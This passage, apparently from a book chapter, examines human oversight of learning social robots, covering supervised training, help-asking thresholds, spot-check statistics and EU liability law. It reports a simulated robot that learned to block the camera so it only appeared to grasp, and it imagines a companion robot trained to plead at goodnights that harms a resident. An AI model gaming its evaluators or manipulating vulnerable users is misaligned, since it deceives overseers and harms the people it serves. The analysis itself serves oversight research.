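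The study had 75 children in three groups of 25. One group played with the robot while it was learning under supervision, and another played later with the trained robot, which chose its actions without supervision. The third had a passive robot that only gave instructions. One supervisor, a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning, did all the training, which took a little over three hours.

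The trained robot used the same kinds of action as the supervisor, with similar timing, but it used some more often and others less often than she had. Children discovered more of the correct pairs of animal and food during the game with the supervised or trained robot than with the passive one. But all three groups learned about equally well, gaining on average 11% of the knowledge they had lacked before the game in the supervised group, 14% in the trained group and 12% in the passive group. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written or even a random policy might have done as well as the learned one.

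The supervisor's measured workload did not fall. The number of suggestions she accepted, the number she rejected and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last. In a published extract from the session with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions in one minute, and she accepted two.

She still reported that the work became easier, and in later sessions she had time to type notes. She seems to have kept rejecting suggestions because the robot made them too often for her to judge each one. In the third session she wrote in her diary, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to." Later she still rejected some that she considered valid. Because the robot treated cancelled suggestions as examples of what not to do, her overload may have taught it to avoid acceptable actions. Another person might have trusted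 the robot sooner, but the study had only one supervisor.

Senft and colleagues thought simulators could not reproduce how complex and unpredictable people are, so they did not train the robot in simulation. Some children in the study waited on purpose, while others played frantically. Ordinary RL with real children would have been slow, and a child who loses trust in a robot after a bad mistake may not regain it. The home robot that practised with a simulated user shows that simulation can work for a narrow task, but its user was an adult who patiently repeated requests.

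The trained robot chose its own actions, but for ethical reasons the supervisor and another researcher stayed in the room with it and the children, close enough to step in.

### What human monitors miss

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Someone who supervises a reliable robot has a similar job, and the events they watch for become rarer as the robot improves.

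People can also trust a machine too much. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues, a robot guided participants through a building before a simulated emergency with smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Overtrust would be especially risky with the robot tutor, which carried out any suggestion that its supervisor did not cancel.

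Human grades are inconsistent too. When *InterSocialBench* gave people the same situation twice, fewer than half made the same first choice both times. A second grader can reveal such inconsistency but doubles the cost of grading.

A monitor can judge only what the recording shows. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. In a lobby, a reviewer who sees only the robot's forward camera would, however carefully they watch, miss a visitor who has to jump out of the way behind the robot.

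### Four places for a person

These weaknesses matter more in some jobs than in others. The table compares four points at which a developer could use a person's time.

| Human check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | When the person works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action early in training | A bad action before anybody experiences it | Faults that take longer to recognise than the delay allows | Throughout early training |
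| Help on request | Situations in which the robot is unsure | Confident mistakes | Whenever the robot asks |
| Random spot checks | Common faults, including unexpected ones | Rare faults, and anything the recording leaves out | After the interactions, for as long as the developer chooses |
| HRI study before release | Discomfort or confusion that people can report | Rare or slow harms, and harms to people who do not take part | Before each major release |

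Having a person approve every action makes most sense when the robot knows almost nothing and its mistakes could upset someone. The robot tutor behaved acceptably from the first session because a person could stop each action. But approving actions is exhausting if the robot suggests one every few seconds. Senft and colleagues recommend giving supervisors more control over the learning process as well as over the robot's actions.

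### Asking when unsure

A supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time if the robot can tell when it needs help and ask for it. A language model's own confidence is a poor guide, because it can be high even when the model is wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that corrects for this using conformal prediction. *SAFE* uses the same method to set its alarm threshold.

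For each instruction, a language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives every option a confidence f between 0 and 1. To set the threshold, developers first collect N example situations and label the correct option in each. They calculate 1 − f for the correct options, so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

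(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

where ε is the share of errors they will accept. If this score is q, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks a person.

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, the position is 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. A visitor hands it a parcel "for Sam", and two people called Sam work in the building. If the model gives them confidences of 0.55 and 0.30, the robot asks which one the visitor means. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot sets off without asking.

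In at least 85% of new situations, the correct option will be among those the robot keeps. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that this holds for nearly any set of 400 examples. It also holds if the model is badly calibrated, but the robot then asks more questions. In tests based on kitchen tasks, the robot produced correct plans at the same rate with Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

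Asking for help raised a robot arm's success rate from 38% to 74% when it had to sort toy food according to someone's partly unstated preferences. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, even though the target allowed it to fail a quarter of them. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would ask less often.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the labelled ones, the person answers faithfully, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. A visitor who says "whatever is easiest" out of politeness is not answering faithfully. The guarantee is also only an average, like the limits in constrained RL, so one group of visitors could suffer all the errors. If the model predicts with high confidence that a silent visitor wants to be left alone, the robot won't ask.

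*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each as a video, and has a VLM describe the outcomes in words. The VLM then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If only one outcome passes the threshold, the robot acts. If several options pass, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls and demonstrate.

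The table shows the share of steps that needed human intervention. A spoken question counts as one step.

| How interventions start | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| A person watches and decides | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Several copies of the policy disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

These figures understate the saving over a human watcher because they leave out the time spent watching. However, Yuan and colleagues had to recalibrate the threshold after the robot learned from the demonstrations. A robot that improves often would therefore keep needing newly labelled examples.

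Other researchers have changed how the robot detects doubt, or whom it asks. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to recognise when a VLA needs help from changes in the VLA's uncertainty, and uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline. Training on detailed labels gave the most reliable results, so teaching a robot when to ask for help also takes people's time. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an unsure robot can ask other robots as well as users. However, another robot with the same language model may be just as mistaken about manners.

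### When help is worth asking for

A person can't always help a robot that is stuck. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a four-legged exploration robot to estimate both how well it would do alone and how useful an intervention would be. The robot learned from 134 recorded and simulated missions, and its reward depended mainly on whether the explored area grew.

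Twenty people then supervised a real robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had found. In one session, they received no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten seconds. In the remaining session, the robot used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
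|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found it hard to split their attention between the two tasks and said that alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs. So constant monitoring gave the worst results on both area and workload, at least for people with another task. But the learned alerts depended on a map that showed immediately whether an intervention had worked, and a reception robot has no similarly immediate measure of whether a visitor is comfortable.

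### One supervisor, several robots

When robots call for help only occasionally, one person can supervise several of them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that companies such as Amazon and Waymo already have fleets that call remote operators. It proposes measuring return on human effort, which *IIFL* (2023) defines as the fleet's average performance divided by the human effort it requires. In a simulation with 100 robots, *Fleet-DAgger*'s method of deciding which robots got help scored up to 8.8 times as high on this measure as the other methods tested.

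Sharing a supervisor usually makes each robot do somewhat worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), an operator guided robots that had to push objects aside. The robots succeeded in 70% of attempts when the operator guided one at a time and 60% when the operator guided four in parallel. Each rate comes from 40 attempts, so the difference is only four successes. If every attempt ran to the time limit, 20 attempts would take 100 minutes one at a time and 25 minutes in parallel, so the operator would achieve 0.14 successes a minute with one robot and 0.48 with four.

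Part of the loss comes from switching. In *PATO* (2022), people with software assistance collected more demonstrations with four simulated robots than with fewer, but they lost effective control time each time they moved between robots. In *Web-based Experiment on Human Performance in Dual-Robot Teleoperation* (Wan and Zhou, 2022), people steered simulated robots by hand to push a box, and even two robots were hard for one person to manage.

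Social robots have a further problem, because a visitor will not wait for help as a box would. If each robot needs one minute of help in every ten, ten robots would fill all of one supervisor's time, and calls that come at random would often overlap. When one robot calls, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help (1 − 0.9⁹), which leaves a visitor standing at a robot that says nothing useful. With four robots, the chance is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

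*Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) describes combining live conversation with scheduled movement as a challenge specific to these robots. It reports that one operator could effectively control four robots with the system it presents. *How many social robots can one operator control?* (Zheng, Glas and colleagues, 2011) proposes customer satisfaction as an important measure of how well an operator and their robots perform together. A developer who counted only completed conversations could keep adding robots while visitors waited longer.

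### What spot checks can show

Robots that never ask for help still need checking, and the simplest way is to review a random sample of recordings. If a reviewer watches 300 interactions and finds no fault, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, because a robot with that rate would have about a 5% chance of showing no faults in the sample (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a lobby with 1,000 visitors a day, the robot could still be mistreating about ten of them daily. When the reviewer finds no faults, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of interactions reviewed, so halving it takes twice as many reviews.

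A fault that occurs once in 1,000 interactions has only a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 reviewed ones (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires reviewing 2,995 interactions. At two minutes each, that takes about 100 hours, compared with ten hours for 300.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If she notices only 80% of them, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after a clean sample of 300. If the camera never shows a fault, the sample provides no information about how often it occurs. Estimates are also less certain for small groups. If only 15 of the 300 visitors use wheelchairs and none of them has trouble, the rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 18%.

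### Choosing which recordings to review

Runtime monitors already produce scores that could rank recordings by how dangerous they look. Reviewing the highest-scoring recordings is a natural choice for a developer with little time, but it works well only for faults that raise the score.

Suppose a robot records 10,000 interactions in a month, and its developer can review 500 of them. In 20 of the recordings the robot bumps into somebody, and in another 20 it keeps talking to a visitor who is too polite to leave. A random selection of 500 would contain one case of each fault on average. If the developer instead ranked the recordings by a risk score based on distance and sudden movements, the top 500 might include 18 of the bumps. But they might include none of the polite visitors, who stood still and smiled, so the score would be worse than random selection at finding that fault.

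Such a blind spot appeared in the drawer experiments. Wrong-object failures received some of Robometer's highest scores, so a person who reviewed only the lowest-scoring attempts would have missed many of them. Labelling a batch of executions before training avoided this because the batch did not depend on the score.

The developer could instead review the 400 riskiest recordings and choose 100 at random from the rest. That gives only about a 19% chance of seeing one of the polite visitors in a given month, but about a 92% chance over a year if the fault stays equally common. If reviewers keep finding faults in the random sample, that also shows that the risk score is failing to catch some faults.

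### A study before release

Recordings may never show that the polite visitor was unhappy, but an interviewer could ask him. This is the main reason to require an HRI study before release. A study can also measure whether the robot achieves its purpose, if the researchers choose the measure and the pass mark in advance.

Whether the robot tutor would have passed a test depends on what the test measured. Children discovered more correct pairs with the tutor than with a passive robot that offered no help, but they learned about as much from the game with either one. Without the passive group for comparison, the tutor group's average learning gain of 14% might have looked like successful teaching.

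Even if the robot upset one child in 20, there would be a 28% chance that a group of 25 included no upset child. Senft and colleagues let children with special educational needs play with the robot but excluded them from the data, so the results do not show how well it would suit them. A school that wanted to use the robot with these children would need a separate study, with suitable measures and someone present who knows how each child shows distress.

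## Who is answerable for behaviour that nobody watched being learned?

A robot can pass its study before release and still harm somebody afterwards. The person harmed, or a regulator, could turn to the developer of the robot's AI model, the robot's manufacturer, the operator that put it in a lobby or care home, or an evaluator that tested it. If the robot learned the harmful behaviour overnight in a simulator, all four can truthfully say that they didn't see it learn the behaviour.

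### What each of them can know

| Party | What it can know | What it usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaved when it left the company | What the robot maker's later training rewarded |
| Robot maker | The reward, the training data, the test results and the version each robot runs | Which behaviour earned the reward, unless somebody looks at the executions |
| Operator | How the robot behaves in its own building | How the training worked, or whether other buildings have the same trouble |
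| Evaluator | How the robot did in the cases it tested | What happens in other cases, or after the next update |

The maker has the most information, and what it doesn't know is partly its own choice, because it could have stored the executions and reviewed a sample even if nobody watched the training. European Union (EU) law also gives the maker most of the duties.

### The laws and their dates

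The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines with powered moving parts, which include many robots. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, determines who must compensate people harmed by a defective product.

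| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 |
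| AI Act: high-risk AI in products, and matching rules for machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Two of these dates reflect small corrections to the published rules. One moved the start of the Machinery Regulation from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, and the other set the cut-off for the liability rules at 8 December. Member states also have to pass national laws to implement the liability directive by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Only the first two rows of the table therefore apply in October 2026. A robot that goes on sale in November will generally stay under the old liability rules, even if a harmful update arrives years later.

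### Oversight of the robot in use

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The Omnibus left this article unchanged.

Article 14 doesn't require anybody to watch the training. A maker could train a policy in a simulator with nobody present and still comply, as long as a competent person could oversee the finished robot. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that tested its reception robot on real visitors might therefore lose the exemption, which it would keep if it used simulated ones.

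Other articles affect training indirectly, because the maker of a high-risk system must comply with them before selling it. Article 9 requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 11 requires the maker to document the system, including how it was trained. If the system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires the maker to limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later learning. The automatic logs required by Article 12 record what happens while the system operates, so they would not show how a robot learned to interrupt people.

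Article 10 sets quality criteria for training data, but it fits RL poorly. As amended by the Omnibus, it applies in full to systems trained "with data", while systems developed in other ways need to meet only its rules on test data. A policy that learned entirely by trial and error in a simulator produced its own experience, so its maker could argue that there was no training data set to check. A regulator could counter that the recordings used to build the simulated people and the examples used to train the reward model are data sets that shaped the policy.

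### Which social robots are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for. The first case applies only if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Learned greetings would normally be excluded.

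A learned person detector that triggers the brakes, however, would need an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the machinery rules, lists six categories that require one, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Machinery with such a system built in also needs the assessment, but only for that system. The assessor would examine how the robot detects people and could ignore how it talks to them.

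The second route depends on a list of uses in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes education and emotion recognition. The table applies both routes to robots like those discussed so far.

| Robot | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist with learned greetings and a hand-written distance filter | Probably not | The learned part has no safety function |
| The same robot with a learned detector that triggers the brakes | Probably | A learned safety function needs an outside assessment |
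| School tutor that assesses what a child has learned and adapts the lesson | Usually | Assessing learning is on the list of uses |
| Companion that infers sadness from a face or voice | Usually | Emotion recognition is on the list |
| Companion that only converses | Probably not | Neither route applies |

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, but the maker has to document this. A toy or medical robot can also be high-risk under the law for its kind of product.

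Under the AI Act's entry on emotion recognition, a robot that reads discomfort from visitors' faces can count as high-risk, which is awkward for developers who want to use people's reactions in place of a supervisor. In workplaces and schools, the Act bans inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices except for medical or safety reasons.

Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act also no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, covering risk management, data, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over Article 25, under which suppliers of models and tools have to give the maker information and technical access, or Article 26, under which operators have to assign competent people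 to oversight. A robot maker might then have to explain a policy without any right under the AI Act to learn how its supplier trained the underlying model, and would have to secure that right by contract.

### What machinery law asks of a robot that learns

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, asks whether the term covers only machines that keep learning after release or also those whose policy is fixed before sale. The regulation requires makers to assess hazards they can foresee as part of the machine's "intended evolution" after it goes on the market, which favours the narrower reading. If that is correct, the special rules do not apply to a machine whose policy is fixed before sale, even if nobody watched its training.

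For machines the term does cover, the rules resemble the technical safeguards described earlier. The robot may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The maker must enable the recording of safety-related decisions and keep those records for a year. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These records begin after release, so they too leave out the original training.

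The regulation also covers some psychological harm. Makers have to minimise psychological stress for operators, and the robot should respond to people appropriately through words, gestures and facial expressions. But an "operator" is somebody who installs, runs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, which excludes a visitor to a lobby. Another provision, which apparently protects anybody, requires makers to prevent stress from interacting with the machine. But it belongs to a section on the risks of moving parts, so it would fit the woman the robot cornered better than a lonely man it flattered.

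Under one rule for operators, makers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a design that relies on somebody watching the robot all day would be hard to defend.

The regulation does not cover some social robots. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances for domestic use if other electrical or radio rules apply to them. It does not define a household appliance, so the maker of a home companion could claim that its robot is one. The EU's general product safety law would then apply, under which makers must also consider a product's learning functions.

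### What the standards cover

Laws like these set goals, and technical standards describe how to meet them. Until the EU publishes standards under the Machinery Regulation, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, on the state of the science, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

The main standard for robots that serve people is ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014. iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* records that the final draft of a new edition entered formal approval on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers service robots in homes and businesses, but not industrial or medical robots, and bases its requirements on physical contact between robots and people.

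The contents list of an earlier draft, published by ISO (2024), shows that for most hazards the manufacturer first makes the design itself safe, then adds safeguards, tells users about the remaining risks and verifies the result. Mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot each have a heading and about a page of text, while robot motion has about eight pages. None of the headings in the chapter on general safety mentions learning or training.

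ISO is also working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, as walking humanoids do. It is for industrial robots, so the maker of a humanoid receptionist would have to combine two standards, neither of them written for a walking robot that chats with visitors.

### A companion that discourages goodbyes

Suppose a company sells a companion robot to care homes from March 2027. In September it installs an update that it trained in simulation, rewarding long conversations and behaviour that a reward model rated as warm. Nobody reviewed the robot's behaviour during training. When residents now say good night, the robot tells them how lonely it will be. One resident stays up late with it for months and develops an anxiety disorder.

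Before the sale, the company had to assess the robot's risks, including stress from interacting with it. But the Machinery Regulation requires no trial with people and sets no method for testing a goodbye. The company could also argue that the provision on stress covers only the robot's movements. A robot that only converses is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so that Act's testing duties would not apply.

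If the robot also read emotions from residents' faces, it would fall into a high-risk category, but the duties for that category don't start until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before then exempts that unit and later ones of the same design until the design changes significantly. The company and the authorities could disagree about whether a new control policy in the same body is a significant change.

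The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation already applies. The exception for machinery covers only high-risk AI, so it does not lift the ban here. One part of the ban concerns "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the company would reply that it never intended any. Another part forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not use the word "purposefully", so it suits a case in which RL found the technique by itself. Regulators would still have to show actual or likely significant harm, and a few late nights might not be enough.

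The record-keeping rules help less, because the logs that machinery law requires concern safety software, and the company would say that the conversation policy is not safety software. The company may therefore have no duty to keep the conversations, reward scores or executions from training.

The company's duty to report depends on what it finds out. Once it has reason to believe that the robot breaks the machinery rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot. If the robot endangers health, the company must also tell the national authorities immediately. Care home staff see the residents every night, but the Machinery Regulation does not require the home to report what they see. If staff assume that residents simply enjoy the robot, the company may never hear of the problem.

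### Who pays

The resident has a better claim under the Product Liability Directive, because she does not have to prove that anybody was careless. She has to show that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so her anxiety disorder counts. It would not compensate a resident who only lost sleep and felt foolish.

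A court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of its intended users when deciding whether it is defective. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from a software update within the maker's control. The company supplied the update, so it can't use this defence.

The company could still argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is whether the defect was discoverable, so proving that nobody had looked would not help the company. De Freitas and colleagues had described manipulative goodbyes in companion apps by 2025, and a few recorded conversations would have revealed them in the robot.

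Missing records can hurt either side. If the resident presents a plausible claim, the company has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A company that recorded nothing has nothing to disclose, so it could benefit from not monitoring what the robot learned. The directive partly corrects this. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the resident shows that this is likely. Suppose the care home's own notes show that residents used to stay one minute after saying good night and now stay five. The company would then have no records to rebut her claim.

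The other parties are harder to reach:

- The developer of the language model is liable if its model was a defective component that made the robot defective. If the model ended conversations politely before the robot maker retrained it, the developer can blame the robot's design.
- The supplier of the reward model may avoid liability, even though its scores taught the robot to plead. A component has to be part of the product or connected to it, and the reward model stayed behind in the training laboratory. The resident could argue that the reward model was itself a defective product, but she would have to prove a longer chain of causes.
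- The care home is not on the directive's list of liable businesses unless it substantially modified the robot itself and then put it into service. National law on negligence or contract may still apply.
- An evaluator that only tested the robot is not on the list either.

The company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the resident, and its liability does not shrink because the care home also made mistakes. If the law makes another business liable too, the company can seek a contribution from that business after paying the resident.

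Laws about conversation can apply to such a robot more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. It exempts simple voice assistants, but a companion robot that builds a relationship would not qualify. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by violations of the law can sue. The reminder would do little for the resident, who is an adult and whose trouble begins in the five minutes after she says good night.

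### Should an outsider test the robot?

The companion shows why testing by the maker may be inadequate. The update lengthened conversations, as the company wanted, so its own measurements would have indicated success. An outside evaluator has no stake in conversation length, can test cases the maker did not think of, and can compare robots from several companies. But if the evaluator's scores come from the same AI model that supplied the reward, the evaluator may approve the same pleading.

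Makers have good arguments for doing the testing themselves. They know the robot's history and can test every version, while an outside evaluator sees a robot for a few days. If an outside assessment takes three weeks and the maker updates the robot weekly, the certificate applies to a policy that has already been replaced. Outside testing also costs small companies proportionally more and exposes trade secrets. And without an agreed standard for a respectful goodbye, a certificate could reassure care homes while giving them little information.

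EU product law uses both arrangements. It requires an outside assessment for learned safety components in machinery, but for some other products it lets the maker assess its own work if it follows recognised standards that cover all the requirements. Self-assessment makes sense for a braking distance, which anyone can measure again, but less so for a companion robot's conversation, because no such standard exists for it and the maker profits when people keep using the robot. Yet machinery law would require an outside assessment of the robot's braking, if that was learned, and not of its conversation.
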